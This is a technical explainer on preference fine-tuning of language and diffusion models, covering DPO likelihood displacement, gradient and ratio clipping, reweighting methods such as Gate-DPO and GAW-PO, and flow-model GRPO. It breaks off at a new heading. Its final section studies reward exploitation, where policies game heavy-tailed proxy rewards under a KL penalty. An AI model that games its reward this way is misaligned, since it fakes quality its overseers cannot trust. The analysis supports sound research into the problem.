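Let a be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and b that of the rejected response's. DPO moves the parameters in the direction a − b. For a small step on one pair, Yuan and colleagues derive

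change in log π(preferred) ≈ C × (‖a‖² − ⟨a, b⟩)

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C × (⟨a, b⟩ − ‖b‖²),

where C is the learning rate times the pair's weight, and ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product. The margin changes by C × ‖a − b‖², so it never shrinks. But the preferred response loses probability whenever ⟨a, b⟩ exceeds ‖a‖², which requires b to be longer than a and to point in a similar direction.

For example, suppose a has length 10, b has length 15, and the cosine between them is 0.8. Their inner product is 120, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes by −20 × C and that of the rejected response by −105 × C.

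Shared wording makes the gradients of the two responses point in more similar directions. Yuan and colleagues showed this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred one became more likely. When the same words followed the label in both responses, the preferred response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. In these longer responses, the gradients for the two labels pointed in opposing directions, while those for the identical words were much more alike and sometimes nearly coincided.

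Before the two responses diverge, each shared word has the same context in both, so its two gradients cancel exactly. After that point, the contexts differ slightly and the gradients of shared words cancel only partly. Yuan and colleagues prove in a simplified model that the preferred response gains probability at the word that differs and loses it at the shared words that follow.

The rejected gradient also tends to have the larger norm, as Yuan and colleagues often observed, perhaps because the tokens of rejected responses become less probable during training. Yan and colleagues claim that the push on an improbable rejected response grows without limit, but like Feng and colleagues, they differentiate with respect to the response's probability instead of the model's parameters. Since DPO weights a and b equally, the push on the rejected response is stronger only to the extent that b's norm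 is larger than a's.

The softmax function determines where the lost probability goes. For example, three tokens might have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 at a position where the rejected response contains the third. If training could adjust the output scores directly, a step of size 1 against that token would change the three scores by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and the probabilities would become 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. Because the rejected token started at only 0.01, most of the top token's gain would come from the middle token, which would lose more than half its probability without appearing in the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect.

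The preferred token's gradient cancels these side effects at the position where the responses first differ. The combined update raises the preferred token's score by 1, lowers the rejected token's by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Squeezing therefore starts after that position, where the two responses no longer share a context.

### What clipping does to such an update

The table compares clipping with other changes to the update, using the numbers from the example above. It gives the change in each log-probability as a multiple of C.

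| Update | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | −20 | −105 |
| Whole update clipped to half its length | −10 | −52.5 |
| Rejected gradient multiplied by 0.7 | +16 | −37.5 |
| Each response's gradient clipped at 10, then subtracted | +20 | −30 |

Clipping the whole update shrinks the changes in the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities by the same factor, without changing their signs. Per-example clipping has the same limitation, because it treats the pair as one example and clips only after the rejected response's gradient has been subtracted from the preferred one's.

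Clipping may not affect such a pair at all. Because a and b largely cancel, a − b has a length of 9.2, less than either of them. If a and b kept their lengths but had unrelated directions, a − b would have a length of 18, and the preferred response would gain probability. A per-example threshold of 12 would shrink the update from this harmless pair by a third but leave the update from the harmful pair unchanged.

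The pair's weight also declines as the margin grows. In the Pythia runs, Mouiche and Bahi found that the average weight on held-out pairs fell by 43.5% over the first 4,500 training examples. They argue that clipping depends on the size of the gradient, whereas squeezing depends on how improbable the rejected response already is and can occur without an unusually large gradient norm. The algebra above supports this argument, but they did not test it by measuring gradient norms or training with different clipping thresholds.

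Step size may still matter, because the equations hold only for small steps. In the sentiment experiment, the gradients met the condition for the preferred response to become more likely, yet it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation was not accurate enough. If the steps were too long, shorter ones might have helped. Frequent clipping would have shortened them with plain SGD, but with Adam, clipping every batch to a lower threshold barely changes the steps.

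The clipping in the last row of the table could work because it acts on each response's gradient before the subtraction. Yuan and colleagues propose something similar, dividing each response's gradient by its norm. For a small step on a single pair, this guarantees that the preferred response does not lose probability and the rejected one does not gain any. The guarantee doesn't extend to a batch, where other pairs also move the parameters. The method also needs two gradients for every pair, which makes it even more demanding than per-example clipping.

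### Gate-DPO: a weaker push on improbable responses

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's part of the margin by a number g between 0 and 1:

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10)),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens. If s is 0.20, g is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as in DPO. If s is 0.05, g is 0.08. A second version replaces s with the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and uses a threshold of 0.005. In this version g never drops below 0.44.

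The gate weakens the push against improbable rejected responses. It also slows the growth of the margin used in the loss, so the pair keeps its weight for longer and continues to raise the probability of the preferred response. In the Pythia runs, the average weight fell by about 25% with gating, compared with 43.5% without it. This weight, which is one factor of the gradient, is therefore larger in Gate-DPO than in DPO, even though Gate-DPO does less damage.

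The table gives changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M. DPO-Shift uses one schedule to weaken the push on all rejected responses, and Cal-DPO adds terms that pull each response's log-ratio toward a fixed target.

| Method | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
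| Gate-DPO, mean probability | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

IPO did much better than DPO even though its squared loss puts no upper limit on a pair's weight, which suggests that oversized weights didn't cause the fall in likelihood. IPO presumably did better because it stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches the target. Gate-DPO reached the same margin as IPO with less damage to unrelated text, so its benefit doesn't come only from learning a smaller margin.

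Gate-DPO made preferred responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models (410 million to 7 billion parameters) and two datasets. The size of the effect is less certain, because in a separate sweep over thresholds with the same amount of training, preferred responses under plain DPO fell by 4.84 instead of 11.90. Gating again turned the fall into a rise.

The evidence that the outputs improved is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers to 30 prompts and favored the gated models 52% to 69% of the time, but they judged only which answer was closer in meaning to a reference. At this small scale, both DPO and Gate-DPO often repeated the same words over and over.

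### When a modified loss produces huge gradients

Gradient size does become a problem when a method multiplies the DPO loss by a weight that can explode. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, proposes a method called MADPO, which trains a reward model first and uses it to weight each pair by

w = σ(c × h) / σ(h).

Here h is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. The coefficient c is above 1 for pairs with similar scores and below 1 for pairs with very different ones. If the reward model scores the rejected response much higher, h is very negative and the denominator is tiny, so the weight can become very large. With c = 0.5, it is about 147 at h = −10 and 22,000 at h = −20. MADPO avoids this by setting the weight to 1 whenever h is below a negative threshold.

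Rho tested this limit on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using pairs of summaries and no gradient clipping. The labels were reversed on 30% of the pairs, all chosen from those where the reward model had strongly agreed with the original label. The gradient norm jumped by orders of magnitude without the limit on weights, but stayed bounded with it, as it did under plain DPO.

The result for plain DPO matches the formula, in which a pair's weight can't exceed β even if its label is wrong. The stress test tracked norms, not response likelihoods, so it can't rule out squeezing in the two stable runs. Clipping would presumably have limited the step length in the unstable run, but the reversed pairs would still have dominated the step direction. Limiting each pair's weight prevents both the oversized steps and the dominance of reversed pairs.

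Attempts to correct an imbalance between preferred and rejected responses can create the same problem. In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO concentrates too much on rejected responses. By their analysis, a full correction would multiply the preferred response's gradient by roughly π(preferred)/π(rejected), which is nearly 500 million if the log-probabilities differ by 20. They found that such multipliers often made gradients too large for stable training. In one of their methods, they therefore replaced the ratio with its logarithm and capped the logarithm, so that the multiplier could not exceed 1.3 in their language-model runs.

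### How β changes the size of the gradient

A smaller β is meant to let the model move further from the reference model. But β also multiplies the gradient, so halving it halves the gradient at the start of training.

In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) measured both effects by training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, with SGD and a fixed learning rate. As β varied twentyfold, from 0.0005 to 0.01, the initial gradient stayed proportional to β to within about 2%. The trained model moved furthest from the reference model in the middle of that range. The KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at the smallest values of β the model hardly moved.

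A simple model explains the peak. Suppose a pair effectively stops contributing once its weight, β × σ(−β × m), falls below some tolerance t. Solving for the margin m gives

m = (1/β) × log(β/t − 1), if β is greater than 2t.

If β is 2t or less, where t is the tolerance, the weight is below the tolerance from the start and the margin stays at 0. If β is large, the weight falls to the tolerance while the margin is still small. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6t. Kruzhilov's fit puts t near 0.0006, so the model would learn nothing when β is below 0.0012, and the margin would be largest when β is near 0.0028.

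The initial gradient is proportional to β, so if its length is 10 at β = 0.1, it is 1 at β = 0.01 and 0.2 at β = 0.002. Clipping at a fixed threshold of 1 shortens the first gradient tenfold and leaves the other two unchanged, so with SGD the runs at 0.1 and 0.01 begin with steps of equal length. A developer who compares these values of β is therefore also comparing different amounts of clipping.

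The threshold would have to shrink in proportion to β for clipping to be equal across values of β at the start of training. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β, which has the same effect with a fixed threshold if the developer also multiplies the learning rate by β to keep the SGD steps the same. Neither adjustment guarantees equal clipping later. In the HelpSteer3 runs, the gradient norm at β = 0.002 rose above the norm at β = 0.01 after the third epoch.

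The DPO loss is a poor guide to the results of such a sweep, because it depends only on the product of β and the margin. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points.

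Adam-type optimizers partly offset the effect of β on step size because they rescale small gradients, but they don't change how large the margin m must be before a pair's weight in the gradient falls. That weight drops to half its starting value when β × m reaches 1.1, which is a margin of 11 if β is 0.1 and about 550 if β is 0.002. With a small β, an Adam-type optimizer can therefore keep lowering the probability of rejected responses in steps of ordinary size, even when those responses are already extremely improbable.

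### Changing the direction of the update

In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 209,000 preference pairs with AdamW, varying β at a fixed learning rate. Plain DPO's average score on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering was highest at about β = 0.02. Below that it fell sharply, and at β = 0.002 the model collapsed, losing almost all of its performance.

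DPO's initial gradient is 50 times smaller at β = 0.002 than at the default of 0.1. A fixed clipping threshold would therefore be less likely to shorten the early gradients in the run that collapsed, which used β = 0.002, than in the run that didn't. The gradients could have grown later, but the collapse could have happened without unusually large ones.

Their method, GAW-PO, weakens the push on those rejected tokens whose suppression would also harm preferred responses. Before training, it computes a gradient for each rejected token and takes its inner product with the gradient of the paired preferred response and with the average gradient of all preferred responses. It keeps the larger of the two results as the token's score and sets

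token weight = σ(−score / largest absolute score in the response).

The weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, and a token unrelated to the preferred responses gets 0.5. If a rejected solution contains correct arithmetic followed by a wrong conclusion, the arithmetic should get a low weight and the conclusion a high one. This weighting reduces the overlap between a and b that makes the probability of preferred responses fall.

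At β = 0.1, GAW-PO did modestly better than DPO, averaging 41.99% on the benchmarks compared with 41.02%. The model averaged 39.86% before preference fine-tuning. GAW-PO did best on 8 of the 11 benchmarks but dropped from 33.3% to 29.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. At β = 0.002, where DPO collapsed, GAW-PO averaged 47.82%, higher than DPO at any β in the sweep.

Because every weight is below 1, GAW-PO also weakens the overall push on rejected responses, and that alone could explain the improvement. Dutulescu and colleagues tested this by giving tokens random or uniform weights with the same mean. Both did worse, so it evidently matters which tokens get the lower weights. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, more than the 40 needed for a training run, but they can be reused for every run on the same data.

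Balanced-DPO, the main method of Ma and colleagues, is much cheaper because it uses only the log-probabilities of the two responses. It multiplies the preferred response's part of the margin by

λ = log π(rejected) / (log π(preferred) + log π(rejected))

and the rejected response's part by 1 − λ. If the log-probabilities are −100 for the preferred response and −150 for the rejected one, the multipliers are 0.6 and 0.4. The rejected gradient then has two thirds of the preferred one's weight, which would be enough to make the preferred response rise in the example with lengths of 10 and 15.

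If the rejected response is more likely than the preferred one, the multipliers are reversed and the preferred response's probability is more likely to fall. Response length also affects the multipliers, since a longer response usually has a lower total log-probability. Even so, Balanced-DPO raised the safety rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 68.2% to 86.2% on the SafeRLHF dataset and from 78.3% to 81.9% on Anthropic's data. Learned models scored the responses, so these gains are in proxy rewards.

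MADPO also improved on DPO by reweighting, but it reweights whole pairs. A language model compared outputs with the original model's, and a version of MADPO that changes only the weights of pairs with similar scores had a win rate minus loss rate of 80–83%, compared with 42–45% for DPO. For c = 4, a pair's weight is 1.34 if the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, and 0.07 if it scores it one point lower. Much of the gain may therefore come from nearly ignoring labels that the reward model mildly disagrees with, which would suppress sincere minority preferences along with mistakes.

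## What is different for image and video generators?

Most image and video generators are diffusion models. In training, a network learns to predict the random Gaussian noise that has been mixed into a clean image. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 10 to 50 steps. Many sequences of partly denoised images can lead to the same picture, so computing its exact probability would require adding up the probabilities of all those sequences, which is infeasible. Only the probability of each step is available, as Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*. Newer flow-matching models predict a velocity, the direction from the clean image to the noise, and preference methods treat them in much the same way.

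Researchers had to adapt both DPO and online training for image and video generators because both methods use output probabilities. The adapted DPO loss lacks one of the limits that keep gradients bounded in language models.

### From probabilities to denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues proposed, compares whole denoising paths instead of final images. The log-probability of a path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so the DPO margin becomes a sum over steps. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) outline the rest of the derivation in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*. Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a curved function to the function of an average, gives an upper bound on the loss that the program can estimate from one random step per pair. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian, whose log-probability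 is a negative squared distance plus a constant. The comparison of probabilities therefore becomes a comparison of squared errors in predicting the noise:

s = [e(preferred) − e_ref(preferred)] − [e(rejected) − e_ref(rejected)]

loss for one pair = −log σ(−k × s), with k = β × T × ω.

Here e is the squared error of the model being trained, e_ref is the squared error of the reference model, T is the number of steps, and ω is a weight that can depend on the noise level. A negative s means the model has improved more on the preferred image than on the rejected one.

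In *Reg-DPO*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) derive the gradient. Let u be the predicted noise minus the true noise, and J the derivative of the prediction with respect to the parameters. Then

gradient = 2k × σ(k × s) × [u(preferred) × J(preferred) − u(rejected) × J(rejected)].

The weight in front is at most 2k, similar to the bound in ordinary DPO, but the error vectors u are unbounded. In a language model, the gradient with respect to the output scores has a norm of at most √2, whereas in Diffusion-DPO the corresponding gradient grows with the error, so moving a prediction away from its target makes the next gradient larger. If the weight stayed constant and training could adjust the prediction directly, the rejected error would grow exponentially.

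The logistic factor prevents this when only the rejected error grows, because the weight then shrinks much faster than u lengthens. But if both errors grow together, the weight can stay the same. For example, if both squared errors rise from 0.1 to 0.4, s and the weight don't change, while both error vectors double in length.

The noise level also changes the scale of the gradient. Suppose the noisy image is √a times the clean image plus √(1 − a) times the noise. An error in the model's estimate of the clean image then produces an error in its estimate of the noise that is √(a/(1 − a)) times as long. This factor is about 10 for a nearly clean image (a = 0.99) and about 0.1 for a very noisy one (a = 0.01), so the same error in the clean image produces a noise error 99 times as long in the first case. Models make smaller errors in estimating the clean image when it is nearly clean already,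 which offsets part of the difference, and ω can offset more.

*Timestep Weighting* (2026) points out that the choice of prediction target implicitly weights some noise levels more than others. An earlier online method that trains on prediction errors degraded image quality. Weighting those errors as if the model predicted the clean image instead of the velocity substantially reduced this degradation for several rewards.

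### Limiting the push on rejected images

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of human choices between images. The errors on preferred and rejected images both tended to rise even as the margin widened, and longer training produced oversaturated colors and texture artifacts. Small models can fail in this way too. Jiang, Wen and Liu trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, with four preferred clusters and four rejected ones, and Diffusion-DPO overfitted and lost variety when training ran too long.

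Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) limited the rejected error directly in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*. Their method, TDPO, pairs one image with two captions instead of one caption with two images. A language model changes a detail of the original caption, such as "inside" to "outside", and the image generator learns to denoise the image better when given the correct caption. Without a limit, image quality degraded after several hundred steps. TDPO therefore replaces the rejected error with

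min( e(rejected), e_ref(rejected) + b ),

where b is a fixed bound. Once the error passes the bound, the rejected term contributes no gradient, while the preferred term still does. Like ratio clipping, the clamp stops a push without reversing it. It also keeps the pair's weight from falling further as the rejected error grows, so the preferred image continues to influence training.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was first trained on captioned images with ordinary supervised learning, then fine-tuned separately with each preference method. On 400 test prompts, ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences, rated TDPO's images above those of the original model 82% of the time. The supervised model scored 76% before any preference training and 70% after Diffusion-DPO. These results don't show how much the clamp contributed, because TDPO also used different pairs and the comparison includes no TDPO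 run without the clamp.

Fu and colleagues instead shrink the rejected gradient when it would harm the preferred image. If a and b are now the parameter gradients of the preferred and rejected errors, a small step does not raise the preferred error as long as the multiplier on b is at most

‖a‖² / ⟨a, b⟩.

This is the same condition that determines whether a preferred response loses probability in language-model DPO. In the earlier example, with gradients of length 10 and 15, the limit is 100/120, or 0.83. Computing this limit exactly made training take about 72% longer, so Diffusion-SDPO uses the error vectors u instead of the full gradients. It then reduces the result by a safety margin and caps it at 1. If the two error vectors point in similar directions and the rejected one is ten times as long, the multiplier is at most about 0.1, so the rejected image can't dominate. If they are nearly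 perpendicular, the method may leave even a very long rejected vector unchanged.

The scores below come from learned models of human preference, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5) and the larger SDXL.

| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | −0.05 | 0.2290 | 0.90 |
| Supervised, preferred images only | 0.2168 | 0.66 | 0.2228 | 0.85 |
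| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.17 | 0.2288 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.62 | 0.2308 | 1.03 |

On SD 1.5, the safeguard did about as well as supervised training, which ignores the rejected images. The safety margin was 90%, which keeps the rejected gradient to at most a tenth of its limit, so the method was already close to supervised training. On SDXL, supervised training made the model worse and the safeguarded version improved it slightly, so the rejected images evidently carried useful information. A constant multiplier on SD 1.5 gave more than 60% of the gain in PickScore over Diffusion-DPO, so most of the benefit on that model seems to come from reducing the influence of rejected images in general rather than from adjusting the multiplier for each pair.

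### A supervised term for video

Du and colleagues studied the problem in Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. They trained it to continue a starting image, using 12,000 pairs in which a real video was the preferred example and the model's own video the rejected one. Under plain DPO, the pair weight and the loss dropped abruptly while both errors rose sharply. The videos developed a grid-like blur, and some runs collapsed.

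An oversized pair weight can't explain the collapse, because the weight was falling at the time. The gradients could still have been large if the error vectors grew enough, but Du and colleagues did not track the gradient norm. Even if the gradients were small, the steps could have been large, because Adam-type optimizers rescale gradients.

Their remedy, Reg-DPO, adds r × e(preferred) to the loss. By default, r equals the current pair weight, so the preferred gradient counts twice as much as the rejected one. This gives the same balance as a multiplier of 0.5, well below the limit of 0.83 in the example with lengths of 10 and 15. The supervised term also keeps pulling the model toward real videos after the preference term has faded. Du and colleagues tried five fixed values of r and four multiples of the pair weight. Larger values made training more stable, and once r was at least about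 as large as the pair weight, quality improved during training instead of declining.

Human raters judged Reg-DPO's visual quality better than DPO's on 169 of 500 test videos, worse on 99 and equal on 232. On another dataset, of human activities, they preferred Reg-DPO 262 times and DPO 129 times, with 104 ties. Supervised training alone reduced the share of videos with substantial motion on this second dataset from 52% to 47%, while DPO raised it to 57% and Reg-DPO to 54%.

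Most of this evidence comes from comparing real videos with generated ones, not from people choosing between two generated videos. When Du and colleagues applied DPO to pairs labeled by people, most automated quality scores fell slightly below those of the starting model. In only 10.9% of the labeled pairs were the two videos clearly different and the preferred one good, so weak labels may be as much of a problem for video as unstable gradients.

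### A probability ratio for every denoising step

Online training treats each denoising step as a decision, much as it treats each token in a language model. Flow-matching models normally denoise without randomness, which would leave the step probabilities undefined. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, two adaptations of GRPO, therefore add Gaussian noise at each step, so that each recorded step has a probability ratio between the new and old models.

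The noise schedule fixes the variance of each step, so the two models differ only in the mean. *NormGuard* (2026) writes the resulting ratio as a comparison of squared distances. Let d be the difference between the new and old means divided by the standard deviation of the step, and let ε be the noise that the old model drew. The formula then simplifies to

log ρ = ⟨d, ε⟩ − ‖d‖²/2.

The first term is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian, with variance λ = ‖d‖². The logarithm of the ratio is therefore Gaussian with mean −λ/2 and variance λ, so the ratio is log-normal. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) prove this in *λ-Controlled GRPO*. The ratio has mean 1, median exp(−λ/2) and variance exp(λ) − 1. For a given starting point, this variance is always finite. The power-law tail found with robot policies requires the new policy to have a wider spread than the old one, but here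 both policies have the same variance.

A log-normal ratio can still be extreme. With λ = 1, only 14% of ratios fall between 0.8 and 1.2, while 25% are higher and 61% are lower. Clipping would therefore remove the gradient from 25% of steps with positive advantages and 61% of those with negative ones, although the model has changed by the same amount in both cases. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) argues that the ratio is too noisy a measure of that change, because the random draw ε alone can decide whether a step is clipped. It instead limits the KL divergence between the two versions of the model. For one step, this divergence is λ/2, which the program can compute from the two means.

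### Why clipping ranges can be as small as 0.0001

Wang, Priye and colleagues note that common code for Flow-GRPO averages the log-probabilities of all the numbers that represent the image, instead of adding them up. With D numbers, this replaces the full ratio ρ with its D-th root, which stays very close to 1. GSPO similarly takes a geometric mean over the tokens of a response.

In their measurements on a small test model, the median ratio at the last denoising step was 0.997, and the log-ratio had a standard deviation of about 0.0009. The reported estimates imply that D was about 16,400, so λ was about 89 for the full ratio. Without the averaging, a typical ratio would have been below 10⁻¹⁹.

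A clipping range of 0.2 would never take effect on ratios this close to 1. *PCPO* (Lee and Ye, 2025) lists a range of 0.0001 for all ten of its training setups, which cover three online methods and several image generators. This range is less strict than it looks, because for an image represented by 16,384 numbers, an averaged ratio between 0.9999 and 1.0001 corresponds to a full ratio between about 0.19 and 5.1.

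Averaging also makes clipping remove the gradient more often from steps with a negative advantage. It divides the downward shift of the log-ratio by D but the log-ratio's variance by D², so the mean ratio falls below 1. In the small test model, a clipping range of 0.0001 would have put nearly all ratios below the lower limit, so almost every step with a negative advantage would have lost its gradient and almost every step with a positive advantage would have kept it.

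*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports this imbalance in larger models. Clipping rarely acted at high noise levels and acted too often at low ones. Their correction offsets the ratio's downward shift and removes the factor that depends on the noise schedule, so one clipping range can work for all steps. They also even out the gradients across noise levels. In their experiments on SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev, image quality held up better at similar rewards. *UniGRPO* (2026), a method for models that reason in text before generating an image, adopts the same correction to the ratio.

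*λ-Controlled GRPO* instead predicts the shift and spread from λ, and rescales the log-ratio so that its standard deviation equals the clipping range. A range of 0.2 then works again, but clipping no longer measures how far the model has moved, because about 31% of the rescaled ratios fall outside the range whatever the size of λ, except when the movement is very small. The method therefore uses a separate factor to shrink the gradient at steps where λ exceeds a budget. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, it scored higher than the best earlier correction on both text rendering and PickScore. In the small test model, a related correction nearly eliminated the shift but left the reward essentially unchanged.

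### Uneven steps and collapse

Lee and Ye traced unstable training to the weight that the denoising process gives each step. The weights differ widely between steps, though nothing about the reward justifies this. In a flow-matching model, the ratio depends on the change in predicted velocity multiplied by a factor w, and the gradient also scales with w. Under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule with equal step lengths, w is proportional to √((1 − t)/t), where t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, so w is nine times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. For the older diffusion sampler they studied, the weights span orders of magnitude.

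The PCPO method makes the weights equal for the diffusion sampler and proportional to step length for flow-matching models. It also replaces ρ − 1 in the loss with log ρ, which is less prone to rounding errors when ratios are very close to 1. Clipping became less frequent, and training reached the same reward in 20% to 29% fewer epochs.

Lee and Ye use "model collapse" to mean a loss of both image quality and diversity. DDPO, the older method they compared with PCPO, produced blurry, similar-looking images at a reward level where PCPO's images remained clear and varied. In the DanceGRPO experiment with FLUX, PCPO reduced a measure of distance between generated images and a reference set from 46.2 to 40.4 (lower is better), and human evaluators preferred its images. Measured diversity did not improve significantly in the DanceGRPO experiments, so the evidence is stronger for quality than for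 diversity.

All ten setups clipped the gradient norm at 1, including the baselines that collapsed. Norm clipping was not enough to prevent collapse, as expected if the problem is how the gradient is divided among steps. Lee and Ye also cite a report from DanceGRPO users that aggressive norm clipping destabilized training, and call for research into what produces the large gradients. They suggest that ratio clipping contributes to collapse by discarding rare samples, but they did not test this separately. A step can also have an extreme ratio because of its noise draw, even if the finished image is ordinary.

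### Where a heavy tail could still arise

No one appears to have published a tail index for gradient noise in preference fine-tuning of image or video generators. The log-normal result does not determine this index, because it holds for one partly denoised image at a time, and λ varies between images. If λ followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the full ratio would have a tail index of 2 and infinite variance. But taking the D-th root multiplies the tail index by D, so even then the averaged ratios in common code would have an extremely light tail.

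The error vectors and the noise level are more plausible sources of heavy-tailed gradients. In a flow-matching model, a mistake about the clean image causes a velocity error 1/t times as long. If the mistakes were equally large at every noise level and training sampled t evenly between 0 and 1, the velocity errors would have a tail index of 1, up to a limit set by the smallest t. Real mistakes shrink as t approaches 0, so the tail is lighter by an unknown amount. Comparing gradient lengths at fixed noise levels with those across all levels would separate this effect from rare images or pairs that produce large gradients at every level.

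## Do unstable gradients lead to reward exploitation?

People who link reward exploitation to unstable gradients often treat three separate claims as one: that errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, that gradients grow when a model exploits the reward, and that clipping prevents exploitation. Researchers have proved what heavy-tailed reward errors would allow, but the few reward models tested don't seem to have them. Gradients have grown during exploitation in some experiments, though it is unclear which caused which. Those experiments used clipping, and it did not prevent the exploitation.

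### When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that if this proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Their definition of heavy-tailed covers any tail that falls off more slowly than every exponential, which includes power laws and some thinner tails.

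For example, suppose the chance that a response's reward exceeds t is 1/t² for any t above 1. The average reward is then 2, and one response in a trillion scores above a million. Now let a new model produce such responses 0.1% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference model. The divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In this distribution, rewards above a million average 2 million, so the average reward rises from 2 to about 2,000. Going further into the tail is cheaper still. Producing rewards above a billion one time in a million adds the same 2,000 for about 0.00003 nats. If the rewards were Gaussian, a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise their average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

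True quality may not improve at all. The other 99.9% of responses are as good as before, and if the extreme rewards come from errors unrelated to quality, the exploited responses are no better than average. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if error and quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

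This argument concerns which policies exist, not which ones training reaches, so gradient noise plays no part in it. A run that samples 10 million outputs has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of sampling a response whose probability is one in a trillion. Training would have to reach such responses gradually, through more common ones with smaller errors.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly Gaussian, except that the plots for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token strings that Starling would overrate. Outputting the best of these strings 1% of the time would produce about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward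 by less than 0.03. Picking the best of a million ordinary responses produces slightly less divergence. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but samples of this size provide little evidence about rarer events.

A different penalty could penalize rare, extreme shifts more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Rényi divergence, which gives large probability ratios more weight than KL does. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average ratio between new and reference probabilities, taken over the new model's outputs. In the example, 0.1% of outputs have a ratio of a billion, so the average ratio is about a million and the divergence is 13.8 nats, compared with 0.02 for KL. But an order-2 penalty guarantees a limit on the reward gain only if the reward has finite variance,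 and a tail of 1/t² is the borderline case where the variance is infinite. The paper's theorem covers tails that fall off like exp(−t^θ), which are thinner than any power law.

To test the penalty, they had to create a heavy-tailed reward. They raised the scores of an ordinary reward model to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept the signs, which preserves the ranking of responses. They then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and leveled off. Some of the added stability may come from a stronger penalty, because the penalty coefficient was 1 in every run and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence.

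### From an extreme reward to an extreme gradient

An extreme reward produces an extreme gradient only if the training method scales the gradient with the reward. REINFORCE does this, but GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, which caps the advantage at 2.65 for a group of 8 outputs.

Group normalization still lets an extreme reward change which outputs get credit. Suppose eight outputs score 2, 1.5, 1 and so on down to −1.5. Their normalized advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53, and the second-best output gets +1.09. If the scores are raised to the 8th power with their signs kept, the best output gets +2.62 and the second-best gets −0.07. Training then slightly discourages the second-best output, which it would otherwise have strongly reinforced, and the best output alone accounts for half of the total absolute advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that occasional extreme rewards dominated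 the gradient in their KL runs. Under group normalization, an extreme reward can do this without any gradient being unusually large.

The cap also doesn't slow down an ordinary exploit, because a slightly overrated trick can receive the same advantage as a hugely overrated one. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the error does affect its gradient.

### Sharp peaks in the reward

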